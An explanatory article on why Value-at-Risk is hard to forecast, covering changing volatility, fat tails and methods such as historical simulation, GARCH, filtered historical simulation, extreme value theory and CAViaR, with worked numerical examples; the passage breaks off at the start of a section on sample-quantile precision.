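# Why changing volatility and fat tails make Value-at-Risk hard to forecast with any single model

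## Value-at-Risk, changing volatility and fat tails

Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days, usually 1 or 2.5 percent. Banks, fund managers and regulators use it to express market risk as a single sum of money, whether for one trader's positions or a whole firm. VaR is hard to forecast because the volatility of returns changes over time and very large losses occur far more often than they would under a normal distribution (the bell curve). Forecasts are also hard to check, because losses that should occur on only one day in a hundred provide few examples to test them against.

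### Definition and conventions

A portfolio's return is its proportional change in value over a period, here one day. Researchers compute it either as the simple return, (P_t − P_{t−1})/P_{t−1}, where P_t is the value at the close of day t, or as the log return, ln(P_t/P_{t−1}). The two are nearly equal on ordinary days but differ more on very bad ones. A 1 percent fall is a log return of −1.005 percent, while a 10 percent fall is a log return of −10.5 percent.

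A quantile is the value below which a given share of a distribution lies. The 1 percent quantile of daily returns is therefore the return that only one day in a hundred falls short of. VaR is a quantile of the return distribution with its sign reversed, so for a probability p it satisfies

Pr(r_t < −VaR_t) = p,

where r_t is the return on day t. Reversing the sign makes VaR a positive number. If the 1 percent quantile is −2.5 percent, the 1 percent VaR is 2.5 percent, or 2.5 million on a portfolio worth 100 million.

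Researchers often name a VaR by the probability that losses exceed it, while banks and regulators use the probability that losses stay within it. A 1 percent VaR is therefore the same as a 99% VaR, and a 2.5 percent VaR is the same as a 97.5% VaR. The RiskMetrics Group's practitioner guide *Risk Management* (1999) gives the example of a one-day 95% VaR of $11 million, which means that the portfolio should lose more than $11 million on one day in 20, on average.

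VaR is the loss threshold at which a portfolio's bad days begin. Two portfolios can share a 1 percent VaR of 2.5 million even though one typically loses 3 million on its bad days and the other 30 million. The glossary to the international banking rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), can therefore mislead when it defines VaR as "a measure of the worst expected loss" at a given confidence level.

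### Origin, and the levels in use

The idea behind Value-at-Risk (VaR) was in use before the name. In 1980 the US Securities and Exchange Commission set capital requirements meant to cover, with 95 percent confidence, the losses a troubled securities firm might suffer during a 30-day liquidation. Holton (2002), in *History of Value-at-Risk*, counts this as a rudimentary VaR. J.P. Morgan built a firm-wide system in the late 1980s, and from 1990 its VaR figures went into a report for the daily 4:15 PM Treasury meeting in New York and then to the bank's chairman, Dennis Weatherstone. In October 1994 the bank released its method for free under the name RiskMetrics. According to MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001), the release consisted of a fifty-page technical document and a free data set covering roughly twenty markets. Holton considers it heavily publicized but not very new technically.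 In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which national supervisors agree on capital rules for banks, adopted an amendment that let banks use their own VaR models to set capital for market risk. The amendment took effect in 1998.

Those rules shifted attention to the 1 percent level, whereas J.P. Morgan had mostly worked at 5 percent. Under the terms in the Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), a bank had to compute 1 percent VaR every day for a ten-day price move, using at least a year of data. Its capital charge was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR over the preceding sixty business days. Banks complained about the multiplier, but the Committee kept it, partly on the grounds that market prices have "fat tails" and that volatilities can change abruptly.

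The 2.5 percent level came later. Under the Basel Committee's current *Internal models approach*, banks compare their actual results with a 1 percent VaR for the whole bank, and with both a 1 percent and a 2.5 percent VaR for each trading desk. To set capital, the Committee now uses expected shortfall (ES), the average loss on days when the loss exceeds VaR, at the 2.5 percent level.

### How daily returns behave

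*Empirical properties of asset returns* (Cont, 2001) collects the statistical regularities that returns share across many markets and instruments, which financial economists call stylised facts. The ones that matter most for VaR concern the size of price moves.

Volatility, written σ, is the standard deviation of returns. *Broken Symmetry of Stock Returns* (Shao, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) reports a variance of daily returns for the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, that corresponds to a volatility of about 1.13 percent a day between 1980 and 2025. The index grew by roughly 12 percent a year over the same period, or less than 0.05 percent a day. Because the average daily return is so small compared with volatility, a modest error in estimating it has little effect on a one-day VaR forecast.

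That 1.13 percent is an average over very different periods. Large moves in either direction tend to follow large moves, and quiet days tend to follow quiet days. This is volatility clustering, the form that heteroscedasticity (volatility that changes over time) takes in financial markets. *Gaussian Boundary Inference in a Hypergeometric Heavy-Tailed Family* (2026) estimates daily S&P 500 volatility from June 2021 to June 2026 with a GARCH model, in which today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and yesterday's squared return. The estimated volatility stays high for sustained spells during the 2022 fall in share prices and the tariff-driven stress of early 2025. The coefficients on the two terms add up to 0.968, so a jump in variance shrinks by only about 3 percent each day and takes about 21 trading days, or a month, to halve.

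Returns have fat tails when extreme values are more frequent than a normal distribution with the same volatility implies. With a daily volatility of 1.13 percent, a normal distribution would produce a one-day fall of more than 5.65 percent, or five standard deviations, about once in 14,000 years. The S&P 500 had larger one-day falls in October 1987, the autumn of 2008 and March 2020. Kurtosis, a common measure of fat tails, is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, in units of the standard deviation. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and about 17 in a long sample of daily returns on the NASDAQ index. The NASDAQ figure should be treated with some caution because fourth powers give so much weight to a few extreme days that adding or removing one crash can change it a great deal.

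The tail index, α, is a better guide to what lies far out. It measures how fast the probability of a loss falls as the loss grows. Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, give the formal definition: if F is the distribution function of losses, then

(1 − F(tx)) / (1 − F(t)) → x^(−α) as t grows.

Far enough into the tail, a loss x times as large is x^α times as rare, where α is the tail index. With α = 3, doubling the loss makes it eight times rarer. Under a normal distribution, doubling the loss that is exceeded on one day in a hundred makes it about 6,000 times rarer, and this ratio keeps rising further out, so the normal distribution has an infinite tail index. For the Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with fatter tails, α equals the degrees of freedom.

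Estimates of the tail index for shares cluster around 3. Danielsson and Zhou, who trace the knowledge of fat tails to 1963 work by Benoit Mandelbrot and Eugene Fama, find a mean of 3.31 across US stocks, with individual stocks between 1.71 and 5.78. *Retained hidden excess generates memory in price-limited markets* (2026) reports Student-t fits to 13 major stock indices, using data from as early as 1990 to June 2026, with degrees of freedom between 2.41 and 3.99 and a mean of 3.15. A distribution with a tail index below 4 has no finite kurtosis, so the NASDAQ's sample kurtosis of 17 need not settle however long the sample grows. Below 2, the variance is also infinite, and volatility is no longer a usable measure of risk.

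Skewness is asymmetry between gains and losses. Share returns are usually skewed to the left, so the extreme days are more often losses. *Asymmetry in Distributions of Accumulated Gains and Losses in Stock Returns* (2025) describes the loss tail of the S&P 500 since 1980 as far heavier than the gain tail. Shao and colleagues report tail indices of 2.91 for losses and 3.14 for gains, which suggest a smaller gap. With those indices, doubling the size of an extreme loss makes it about 7.5 times rarer, while doubling the size of an extreme gain makes it about 8.8 times rarer. A VaR model that treats both tails alike will therefore tend to understate losses, though skewness is a smaller problem than fat tails or changing volatility.

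### Today's volatility and the far quantile

Most forecasting methods build on one equation for the return on day t:

r_t = μ_t + σ_t z_t.

Here μ_t is the expected return for that day, σ_t is that day's volatility, and z_t is the innovation, the return with its mean removed and divided by the day's volatility. By construction z_t has mean zero and variance one. Putting the equation into the definition of VaR gives

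VaR_t = −μ_t − σ_t q_p,

where q_p is the p quantile of z_t, a negative number for small p. Since μ_t is close to zero over a day, VaR is in effect today's volatility times the size of the far quantile.

A VaR forecast requires estimates of both current volatility, σ_t, and the 1 percent quantile of standardized returns, and the two need different lengths of history. Because volatility changes, the most recent weeks contain most of the information about σ_t. Estimating the quantile well takes a long history because it depends on days that occur only two or three times a year. VaR is the product of the two, so a 20 percent error in either one causes a 20 percent error in VaR.

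A long history is useful only if the shape of z_t stays the same, and researchers disagree about whether it does. *On the Rank Condition of Tail Index Regressions and a Comparative Study* (2025) describes two conflicting results. Einmahl, de Haan and Zhou found in 2016 that the tail index of stock returns varies over time, whereas de Haan and Zhou in 2021 could not reject a constant one for daily S&P 500 returns from 1988 to 2012. The 2025 paper also examines 24,114 trading days between 1929 and 2024 and finds little of the pattern that a changing tail index should produce, but its diagnostic cannot formally separate a changing tail index from a changing scale, so the question remains open.

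The equation also distinguishes the conditional distribution of r_t from the unconditional one. The conditional distribution describes the return on day t given everything known the evening before, and its standard deviation is σ_t. The unconditional distribution pools all days, calm and turbulent. Suppose that z_t is always normal, and that σ_t is 1 percent on 90 percent of days and 3 percent on the rest, with the turbulent days bunched together. Each day's return is then conditionally normal, but the pooled returns have a kurtosis of 8.3. Their 1 percent VaR is about 3.85 percent. If a bank used this figure every day, its losses would exceed it on 1 percent of days in the long run, as intended. But the figure would be wrong every day, because the correct VaR is 2.33 percent on calm days and 6.98 percent on turbulent ones. Nearly all the violations (days on which the loss exceeds the forecast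 VaR) would fall in the turbulent spells, at a rate of one day in ten.

Changing volatility thus creates fat tails by itself. For example, when variance follows an inverse gamma distribution and returns are normal given the variance, the pooled returns follow an exact Student-t distribution. Shao and colleagues start from this result. Thomas Wilson, then at McKinsey, reasoned similarly in 1993, in what Holton describes as the first published attempt to incorporate both changing volatility and fat tails into the VaR measures of trading floors. Wilson replaced the normal distribution with a Student-t because a risk manager has only limited information about volatilities and correlations. Volatility clustering usually explains only part of the fat tails, since dividing each return by an estimate of that day's volatility makes the tails thinner but usually leaves them fatter than normal.

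### A worked example

The table shows the one-day VaR, in millions, of a 100 million portfolio under a normal distribution and under a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance. The calculation ignores the mean return.

| Level | Normal, σ = 1% | Student-t, σ = 1% | Normal, σ = 3% | Student-t, σ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.64 | 1.51 | 4.93 | 4.52 |
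| 2.5 percent | 1.96 | 1.96 | 5.88 | 5.89 |
| 1 percent | 2.33 | 2.65 | 6.98 | 7.95 |

At the 1 percent level, the fat-tailed distribution adds about 14 percent to VaR, while a rise in volatility from 1 to 3 percent triples every VaR figure. A wrong volatility therefore does more damage than a wrong distribution in this example. If returns follow the Student-t distribution and a bank uses the normal figure of 2.33 million, it will see violations on about 1.5 percent of days instead of the expected 1 percent. If returns are normal, as the bank assumes, but it still uses a σ of 1 percent after volatility has risen to 3 percent, it will see violations on about 22 percent of days until it notices.

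How much the shape of the tail matters depends on the VaR level. At 2.5 percent, the normal and Student-t distributions almost agree, at 1.960 and 1.963 standard deviations. At 5 percent, the fat-tailed Student-t gives the lower VaR. Because the two distributions have the same variance, the Student-t must offset its rare huge moves with more days close to zero, which leaves fewer moderately bad days. The two curves cross near the 2.5 percent point and separate quickly beyond it. At the 0.1 percent level, with σ = 1 percent, VaR is 3.09 million under the normal distribution and 5.07 million under the Student-t. A model with the wrong tail can therefore look accurate at 2.5 percent and fail at 1 percent.

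Expected shortfall is more sensitive to the tail than VaR because it averages all losses beyond VaR. At the 2.5 percent level, the normal and Student-t distributions both give a VaR of 1.96 million, but expected shortfall is 2.34 million under the normal and 2.82 million under the Student-t.

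## How the main forecasting methods work and what each assumes

Forecasting methods differ mainly in how they obtain the two components of a one-day VaR, tomorrow's volatility and the tail quantile of the innovations. Historical simulation takes VaR directly from past returns without separating the two components. RiskMetrics and GARCH models estimate the volatility and assume a distribution for the innovations, while filtered historical simulation and conditional extreme value theory estimate both the volatility and the tail of the innovations from the data. CAViaR models forecast the VaR quantile directly, without a volatility model.

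### Historical simulation

In historical simulation, a bank computes the return its current portfolio would have earned on each of the last n days. It sorts these returns from worst to best and uses the sample quantile as its forecast. The 1 percent VaR is the fifth-worst loss when n = 500 and the third-worst when n = 250.

Historical simulation forecasts Value-at-Risk from the losses in a window of the last n days. The bank does not have to choose a distribution, so any fat tails and skewness in the window carry over into the forecast. The method assumes that tomorrow is equally likely to resemble any day in the window and cannot resemble an older one. That would be reasonable if returns were independent draws from a single distribution. When volatility clusters, the forecast is too low in turbulent periods and too high in calm ones. It also can never exceed the worst loss in the window.

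Suppose a bank uses a 500-day window. After a calm period, its portfolio falls 3 percent on Monday, gains 2.5 percent on Tuesday and falls 4 percent on Wednesday. The table lists these three days and all other days in the window with a loss of at least 2.5 percent or an innovation of −2.5 or lower. The volatilities come from a GARCH model, and historical simulation does not use them.

| Day | Return (%) | Volatility σ_t (%) | Innovation z_t |
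|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier day A | −3.6 | 1.60 | −2.25 |
| Earlier day B | −3.1 | 1.00 | −3.10 |
| Earlier day C | −2.9 | 1.50 | −1.93 |
| Earlier day D | −2.7 | 0.90 | −3.00 |
| Earlier day E | −2.5 | 1.00 | −2.50 |
| Earlier day F | −2.2 | 0.80 | −2.75 |
| Earlier day G | −2.0 | 0.70 | −2.86 |
| Monday | −3.0 | 1.00 | −3.00 |
| Tuesday | +2.5 | 1.34 | +1.86 |
| Wednesday | −4.0 | 1.49 | −2.68 |

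Before Monday, the five worst losses are 3.6, 3.1, 2.9, 2.7 and 2.5 percent, so the 1 percent VaR is 2.5 percent. Monday's loss raises the fifth-worst loss to 2.7 percent, Tuesday's gain leaves it there, and Wednesday's loss raises it to 2.9 percent. After three days of very large moves, the forecast for Thursday is only 0.4 percentage points higher than the forecast for Monday. It can stay near that level for up to two years, even if the market becomes very calm, and it will fall when an old large loss drops out of the window, even if nothing has happened in the market.

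*The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation* (Pritsker, 2001) reports that the stock market crash of 19 October 1987 also had little effect on VaR. For an investor holding the S&P 500, a 250-day historical simulation gave almost the same 1 percent VaR on the day after the crash as on the day itself. The crash became the worst loss in the window and moved the previous second-worst into third place, which sets the VaR, but that loss was nearly equal to the one it replaced. For an investor who had sold the index short, the crash was a large gain, so VaR did not rise. It rose only after the market partly recovered over the next two days, when the short position's losses exceeded the forecast both times.

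When a bad day enters or leaves the window, how much a historical simulation forecast changes depends on the gaps between neighbouring losses, which are wide and irregular in the far tail. Engle and Manganelli (2004), in *CAViaR*, warn that VaR will drop sharply a year after a very bad day if the window is one year long. The effect is greatest when the quantile depends on a single day, as in a 100-day window, where the 1 percent VaR is the worst loss.

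In 1998 Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw proposed a variant of historical simulation in which the weight of each return declines exponentially with its age. With a decay factor of 0.99 and 250 days, the newest return gets just over 1 percent of the total weight, so the loss from a crash immediately becomes the 1 percent VaR. This speeds up the response to losses, but the forecast still does not rise after a large gain, even though a large move in either direction usually means volatility has increased.

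### Exponentially weighted variance

The RiskMetrics method estimates volatility with a weighted average of past squared returns in which recent days count most. The estimate for tomorrow is

σ_{t+1}² = λσ_t² + (1 − λ)r_t²,

where λ is a decay factor between 0 and 1. The documentation for arch, a Python library for volatility models, gives 0.94 as the default for daily data. A squared return then loses half its weight in about 11 trading days, and the most recent 75 days carry 99 percent of the weight. The 1 percent VaR is the normal multiplier, 2.33, times σ_{t+1}.

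MSCI describes RiskMetrics as assuming normally distributed returns and exponentially weighted volatility. The weighted average adapts to changing volatility and responds equally to gains and losses of the same size. If the example portfolio starts Monday with a volatility of 1 percent, RiskMetrics gives a volatility estimate of 1.62 percent for Thursday and a VaR of 3.8 percent, compared with a VaR of 2.9 percent under historical simulation.

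The method is simple to run because λ is fixed in advance rather than estimated. Using the same λ for every asset also prevents the estimated covariances from implying a negative portfolio variance, which can happen when a bank estimates each correlation separately.

The main weakness is the normal quantile. Innovations usually have fatter tails than the normal distribution, so a multiplier of 2.33 is too small even when the volatility estimate is correct. Pritsker considers the normality assumption an error of first-order importance. The recursion also lacks a long-run level of volatility. During a long calm period, the estimate keeps falling towards the size of the latest small returns, and after a spike, the model implies that variance will on average stay at its new level. For a one-day forecast, the low estimate after a calm period is the more serious problem.

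### GARCH models

A GARCH(1,1) model adds a constant to the recursion and estimates the weights from the data:

σ_t² = ω + a r_{t−1}² + b σ_{t−1}²,

where ω, a and b are positive and the mean return is set to zero for simplicity. If a + b is below 1, variance tends back towards a long-run level of ω/(1 − a − b). The RiskMetrics recursion is the special case with ω = 0, a = 0.06 and b = 0.94.

To estimate the coefficients, the bank looks for the values that make the returns in its estimation window most likely. With normal innovations, this means minimising the sum over all days of

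ln σ_t² + r_t²/σ_t².

The first term penalises needlessly high volatility estimates, and the second penalises low estimates on days with large moves. McNeil and Frey (1999), in *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series*, explain that the coefficient estimates still converge to the true values when the innovations are not normal, provided the variance equation is right. A bank can therefore use a normal likelihood to estimate volatility and a different distribution for the tail.

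In the example, let ω = 0.02, a = 0.10 and b = 0.88, with returns in percent. The long-run volatility is then 1 percent, and Monday starts at that level. The three large moves raise the variance as follows:

- for Tuesday, 0.02 + 0.10 × 3.0² + 0.88 × 1.00 = 1.80
- for Wednesday, 0.02 + 0.10 × 2.5² + 0.88 × 1.80 = 2.23
- for Thursday, 0.02 + 0.10 × 4.0² + 0.88 × 2.23 = 3.58

Thursday's volatility is the square root of 3.58, or 1.89 percent. With normal innovations, the 1 percent VaR rises from 2.3 percent on Monday to 4.4 percent on Thursday. Tuesday's gain contributes as much to the increase as a loss of the same size would.

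The recursion also gives an estimate of how often historical simulation misses increases in risk. If today's variance is at its long-run level, V, tomorrow's variance is ω + aVz² + bV, where z is today's standardized innovation. This exceeds V exactly when z² is greater than 1. With normal innovations, that happens on about 32 percent of days, so VaR should rise that often. Pritsker proves that a historical simulation forecast can rise only after a violation, which happens on about 1 percent of days if the forecast was correct. With Student-t innovations with 4 degrees of freedom, VaR should rise on about 23 percent of days, still far more than 1 percent.

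#### Innovations with fat tails and skewness

A Student-t distribution addresses the fat tails that remain after the model has accounted for changing volatility. The bank estimates the degrees of freedom, ν, together with the other coefficients. The forecast is then

VaR_t = −σ_t t_ν(p) √((ν − 2)/ν),

where t_ν(p) is the p quantile of the Student-t distribution and the square root rescales it to a variance of one. With 6 degrees of freedom, the multiplier at 1 percent is 2.57, which would raise Thursday's VaR from 4.4 to 4.9 percent.

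A symmetric Student-t assumes the same tail for gains and losses. In one 1,000-day sample of S&P 500 returns that included the 1987 crash, McNeil and Frey found that a fitted Student-t understated the losses and overstated the gains. Skewed versions allow the two tails to differ. For their simulations in *Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models*, Sasaki and Omori (2026) draw from a Student-t with 6 degrees of freedom, multiply negative draws by 1.35 and positive draws by 0.85, and rescale the result to mean zero and variance one. The 1 percent quantile is then 2.95 standard deviations below zero, and the matching quantile for gains is 2.13 above it. A symmetric Student-t with the same degrees of freedom gives 2.57 for both, so if returns followed the skewed distribution, it would understate VaR for a holder of shares by about 13 percent and overstate it for a short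 seller by about 20 percent.

#### Losses that raise volatility more than gains

In share markets, volatility rises more after a fall than after a gain of the same size. Liu and Luger (2026), in *Quantile-based modeling of scale dynamics in financial returns*, cite several studies from the early 1990s that provide strong evidence for this asymmetry. The GJR model, which Glosten, Jagannathan and Runkle published in 1993, represents it with an extra coefficient, g:

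σ_t² = ω + (a + g I_{t−1}) r_{t−1}² + b σ_{t−1}²,

where I_{t−1} equals 1 if yesterday's return was negative and 0 otherwise. Sasaki and Omori simulate a market with a = 0.04, g = 0.10 and b = 0.88. With a constant of 0.03 and a current volatility of 1 percent, a 3 percent gain raises the next day's volatility to 1.13 percent, while a 3 percent loss raises it to 1.47 percent.

Nelson's exponential GARCH, or EGARCH, of 1991 models the logarithm of variance instead:

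ln σ_t² = ω + b ln σ_{t−1}² + a(|z_{t−1}| − E|z_{t−1}|) + g z_{t−1}.

The a term measures whether yesterday's move was larger than usual, and a negative g makes a loss raise variance more than a gain does. EGARCH models the logarithm of variance, which keeps the variance positive whatever the coefficients, whereas GARCH and GJR need restrictions on the signs of theirs. But the logarithm also means that a very large innovation multiplies the variance, which can produce an extreme forecast.

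The direction of the asymmetry depends on the portfolio. A short portfolio of shares gains when the market falls, so its volatility rises more after gains than after losses. A bank that applied coefficients estimated on a share index to a short portfolio would therefore model the asymmetry in the wrong direction.

All these versions assume that the innovations have the same distribution every day, that only the volatility changes, and that volatility depends on past daily returns through one equation with fixed coefficients. An unexpected event can raise volatility within hours, but a model using daily returns cannot reflect it until the day is over. If the long-run level of volatility shifts during the estimation window, the estimate of a + b tends to be too close to 1, so forecasts stay high for too long after a spike. Engle and Manganelli also object that a model estimated from all days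 assumes that extreme returns follow the same process as ordinary ones.

### Filtered historical simulation

Filtered historical simulation combines a GARCH estimate of volatility with the empirical approach of historical simulation. For a one-day forecast, the bank

1. fits a GARCH model to the returns in its estimation window;
2. divides each return by the model's volatility for that day, which gives the innovations;
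3. takes the 1 percent sample quantile of the innovations; and
4. multiplies that quantile by the volatility forecast for tomorrow and reverses the sign.

Dividing by volatility makes days from calm and turbulent periods comparable. In the example, earlier day A had the second-largest loss in the window, 3.6 percent, but its innovation is only −2.25 because volatility was high. Earlier day G had a loss of 2 percent in a very calm period, so its innovation of −2.86 is among the five worst. After Wednesday those five are −3.10, −3.00, −3.00, −2.86 and −2.75. The 1 percent quantile is therefore −2.75, and Thursday's VaR is 1.89 × 2.75, or 5.2 percent. The next table gives the three forecasts for each day, in percent.

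| Forecast for | Historical simulation | GARCH, normal | Filtered historical simulation | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | −3.0 |
| Tuesday | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.7 | +2.5 |
| Wednesday | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.1 | −4.0 |
| Thursday | 2.9 | 4.4 | 5.2 | |

Monday's loss is a violation for all three methods because none of them can predict the first day of a turbulent spell. Their forecasts then respond differently. Wednesday's 4 percent loss exceeds the forecasts from historical simulation and normal GARCH but falls just short of the filtered forecast. On Thursday, the gap between the first two columns comes mostly from volatility, and the gap between the second and third comes from the shape of the tail. The filtered forecast of 5.2 percent is larger than any loss in the window, which plain historical simulation can never produce. The returns are invented, so the table illustrates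 how the methods work but is not evidence of their accuracy.

Barone-Adesi, Giannopoulos and Vosper (1999), in *VaR Without Correlations for Portfolios of Derivative Securities*, designed the method for longer horizons and for portfolios that include options. To simulate ten days, they draw a past innovation at random and multiply it by tomorrow's volatility to get a simulated return for tomorrow. They put that return into the GARCH equation to get the next day's volatility, draw again, and continue to day ten. Repeating this about 5,000 times gives a distribution of outcomes.

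In one worked example, the forecast volatility of a German government bond future for 22 February 1996 is 0.589 percent a day. A random draw picks the standardized innovation from 13 January 1994, which is −1.156. Multiplying it by the forecast volatility gives a simulated innovation of −0.68 percent for 22 February. Through the GARCH equation, that fall raises the simulated volatility for 23 February to 0.611 percent.

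For a portfolio of several assets, Barone-Adesi and colleagues draw all the innovations together from the same past date. If bonds and currencies moved together on that date, they also move together in the simulation, so the bank doesn't have to estimate a correlation matrix. The researchers then reprice each option on every simulated path.

Filtered historical simulation assumes that the innovations are independent and share one distribution, so that calm and turbulent days are interchangeable once each return is divided by its volatility. If the GARCH equation is wrong, some volatility clustering remains in the innovations, and the quantile again mixes calm and turbulent periods. Drawing all assets' innovations from the same date also assumes that the relationships between them are stable. Pritsker considers the method promising but argues that it should allow for correlations that change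 over time. The 1 percent quantile still depends on only five days out of 500, and Pritsker's early analysis suggests that two years of data may contain too few extreme days for an accurate ten-day VaR.

### Conditional extreme value theory

McNeil and Frey follow the same first steps as filtered historical simulation. Their GARCH model, which includes a small autoregressive term for the mean, forecasts tomorrow's μ and σ. They then use extreme value theory to estimate the quantile of the innovations, fitting a smooth curve to the worst innovations instead of taking the sample quantile. The curve uses perhaps 100 days in the tail, whereas the sample quantile depends on one or two, and it can extend beyond the worst innovation observed.

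Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the far tails of distributions. One of its central results, which Balkema and de Haan proved in 1974 and Pickands in 1975, concerns the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold. For nearly all common continuous distributions, the distribution of these excesses approaches the generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises:

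G(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ),

where y is the excess over the threshold, β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. A positive ξ means a fat tail with tail index 1/ξ. For the normal distribution ξ is zero, and the formula becomes 1 − exp(−y/β). A negative ξ means that losses have an upper limit.

To use this result, reverse the sign of the innovations so that losses are positive, and sort them. Choose the k largest out of n, and let the threshold u be the next largest, in position k + 1. A share k/n of the innovations lies beyond u. The estimated probability that an innovation is worse than some x beyond u is then

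(k/n) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ).

Setting this equal to p and solving for x gives the quantile, and multiplying by volatility gives the forecast:

VaR_{t+1} = −μ_{t+1} + σ_{t+1} [u + (β/ξ)((p/(k/n))^(−ξ) − 1)].

The formula applies when p is smaller than k/n, so that the quantile lies beyond the threshold. In the 1,000-day S&P 500 sample, McNeil and Frey used k = 100 and estimated u = 1.215, ξ = 0.224 and β = 0.568 for losses. The table compares the resulting quantiles of the innovations, in standard deviations, with those of a normal distribution.

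| Level | Generalised Pareto | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 2.5 percent | 2.14 | 1.96 |
| 1 percent | 2.93 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 percent | 3.64 | 2.58 |
| 0.1 percent | 5.79 | 3.09 |

The two quantiles agree at 5 percent, but at 1 percent the generalised Pareto quantile is about 26 percent larger. For gains, the estimate of ξ was −0.096, which suggests a thin tail. The method fits each tail separately, so it allows for such a difference between gains and losses.

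#### Choosing the threshold

The limit result holds only far out in the tail. A threshold that is too low biases the quantile estimate, because the k observations then include ordinary days that the generalised Pareto distribution does not describe. Raising the threshold too far leaves few observations, so the estimates of ξ and β vary widely from sample to sample.

McNeil and Frey examined this trade-off by drawing 1,000 samples of 1,000 observations each from a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, whose true 1 percent quantile is known. The mean squared error was lowest at a k of about 100, a tenth of the sample, and changed little as long as k was above about 50. They considered 80 or 150 equally reasonable. The older Hill estimator, which calculates ξ as the average logarithm of the ratio between each of the k largest observations and the threshold, performed well up to a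 k of about 70 and then deteriorated rapidly. Both methods were more precise than the sample quantile, but this result is for independent draws, and the innovations from a fitted GARCH model are only approximately independent.

Even with a well-chosen threshold, the estimate of ξ is quite uncertain. Its standard error in the S&P 500 sample was 0.122, so a range of two standard errors either side runs from just below zero, a thin tail, to 0.47, a tail index of about 2. The method also relies on the GARCH assumptions about volatility. A bank could avoid them by fitting the generalised Pareto distribution to raw returns, but the forecast would then respond slowly to changes in volatility, and the exceedances would cluster, making the estimates less reliable. Engle and Manganelli add that extreme value theory suits only very low probabilities, because its approximation is inaccurate at levels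 such as 5 percent.

### CAViaR

Engle and Manganelli's conditional autoregressive Value-at-Risk, or CAViaR, drops the separation into volatility and innovations. If volatility clusters, so must VaR, and they therefore write a recursion for VaR itself. One version, the asymmetric slope model, is

VaR_t = c₀ + c₁VaR_{t−1} + c₂ × (yesterday's gain) + c₃ × (yesterday's loss),

where the gain is zero on a losing day and the loss is zero on a winning one. A second version uses the absolute return, so gains and losses have the same effect. The indirect GARCH version applies the GARCH recursion to the square of VaR, and would be exactly right if returns followed a GARCH model with independent, identically distributed innovations. In the adaptive version, VaR rises by a fixed amount after a violation and falls slightly after every other day. At the 1 percent level, it takes about 99 days without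 a violation to undo the rise from a single one.

The models were estimated from 2,892 daily returns, starting in April 1986. For the S&P 500 at the 1 percent level, the asymmetric slope model had c₀ = 0.148, c₁ = 0.873, c₂ = −0.014 and c₃ = 0.497, with returns in percent. If VaR is 2.5 percent today and the index loses 3 percent, VaR rises to 3.8 percent tomorrow. If the index gains 3 percent, VaR falls slightly, to 2.3 percent.

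The coefficients come from quantile regression, which Koenker and Bassett introduced in 1978. Let q_t = −VaR_t be the quantile that the recursion gives for day t. Quantile regression chooses the coefficients that minimise the average of

[p − I(r_t < q_t)] (r_t − q_t),

where I equals 1 on a violation and 0 otherwise. At p = 0.01, a return above the line q_t costs 0.01 for each percentage point of distance, while a return below it costs 0.99. Lowering the line slightly therefore saves 0.99 for every violation and costs 0.01 for every other day. The savings and costs balance when 1 percent of days lie below the line, which is the definition of the 1 percent quantile. No distribution enters the calculation.

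A fitted CAViaR model has close to the right number of violations in its own sample by construction. Engle and Manganelli's three non-adaptive versions had between 28 and 30, against an expected 29. This match is weak evidence of how the model will perform on new data, and 29 violations are very few for estimating three or four coefficients. The precision of the estimates depends on how many returns lie near the quantile, and at 1 percent few do. In the indirect GARCH model for the S&P 500, the coefficient on yesterday's squared return was 1.06 with a standard error of 1.10. With an estimation window of 1,000 days, a bank would have only about ten violations to work from.

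The minimisation is also difficult because the criterion is not smooth in the coefficients, and a search can stop at a poor solution. Engle and Manganelli tried at least 10,000 random sets of starting values for each model, kept the best few and ran two optimisation routines from each.

CAViaR allows the tail to behave differently from the rest of the distribution. It can describe a market in which volatility is constant but the shape of the innovations changes, which GARCH cannot do. But it assumes that the chosen recursion is right for the quantile and that its coefficients stay fixed. Pritsker points out that a bank has to re-estimate the model whenever its portfolio changes, and can't tell from the forecast which market prices caused a rise in risk.

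Estimating each VaR level separately can also produce contradictory figures, with the 2.5 percent VaR above the 1 percent VaR on some days. Liu and Luger avoid this by using CAViaR recursions for a pair of quantiles, one in each tail, that share the same persistence. They use the distance between these quantiles as a measure of scale and divide returns by it. They then take a more extreme quantile of the rescaled returns and multiply it by the current scale, much as filtered historical simulation does with volatility.

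### Score-driven, intraday and pretrained models

CAViaR forecasts VaR but not expected shortfall. Score-driven models forecast both. Each day they adjust the two forecasts in the direction that would have reduced a joint loss function, whose expected value is lowest when both forecasts are correct. Liu and Luger explain that in the version Patton, Ziegel and Chen published in 2019, the forecasts respond to violations and otherwise drift back towards a long-run level. For 1 percent forecasts, most of the information therefore comes from a few days.

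Intraday data can help because they provide many observations a day. Realized GARCH models update volatility using realized variance, the sum of squared returns over short intervals such as three minutes. Sasaki and Omori use realized quantiles, which scale up a low quantile of the day's intraday returns to estimate daily VaR directly. This method assumes that the tails of three-minute and daily returns are linked, and that intraday prices reflect risks that may appear overnight, when the market is closed.

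Pretrained time-series models are neural networks trained on large collections of series from many fields. A bank can give one its recent returns and get a forecast distribution without fitting a model to its own portfolio. The approach assumes that the patterns in the training data carry over to financial returns, including their far tails. Some of these models output only the deciles from 10 to 90 percent, so a 1 percent VaR needs either further training or a separate assumption about the tail.

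## What theory says about estimating a rare loss from few observations

Few past days lie near the 1 percent quantile, so any estimate of it is imprecise. Statistical theory gives the size of these errors for idealised data and explains why errors in estimating volatility lead to errors in estimating the tail.

### The precision of a sample quantile

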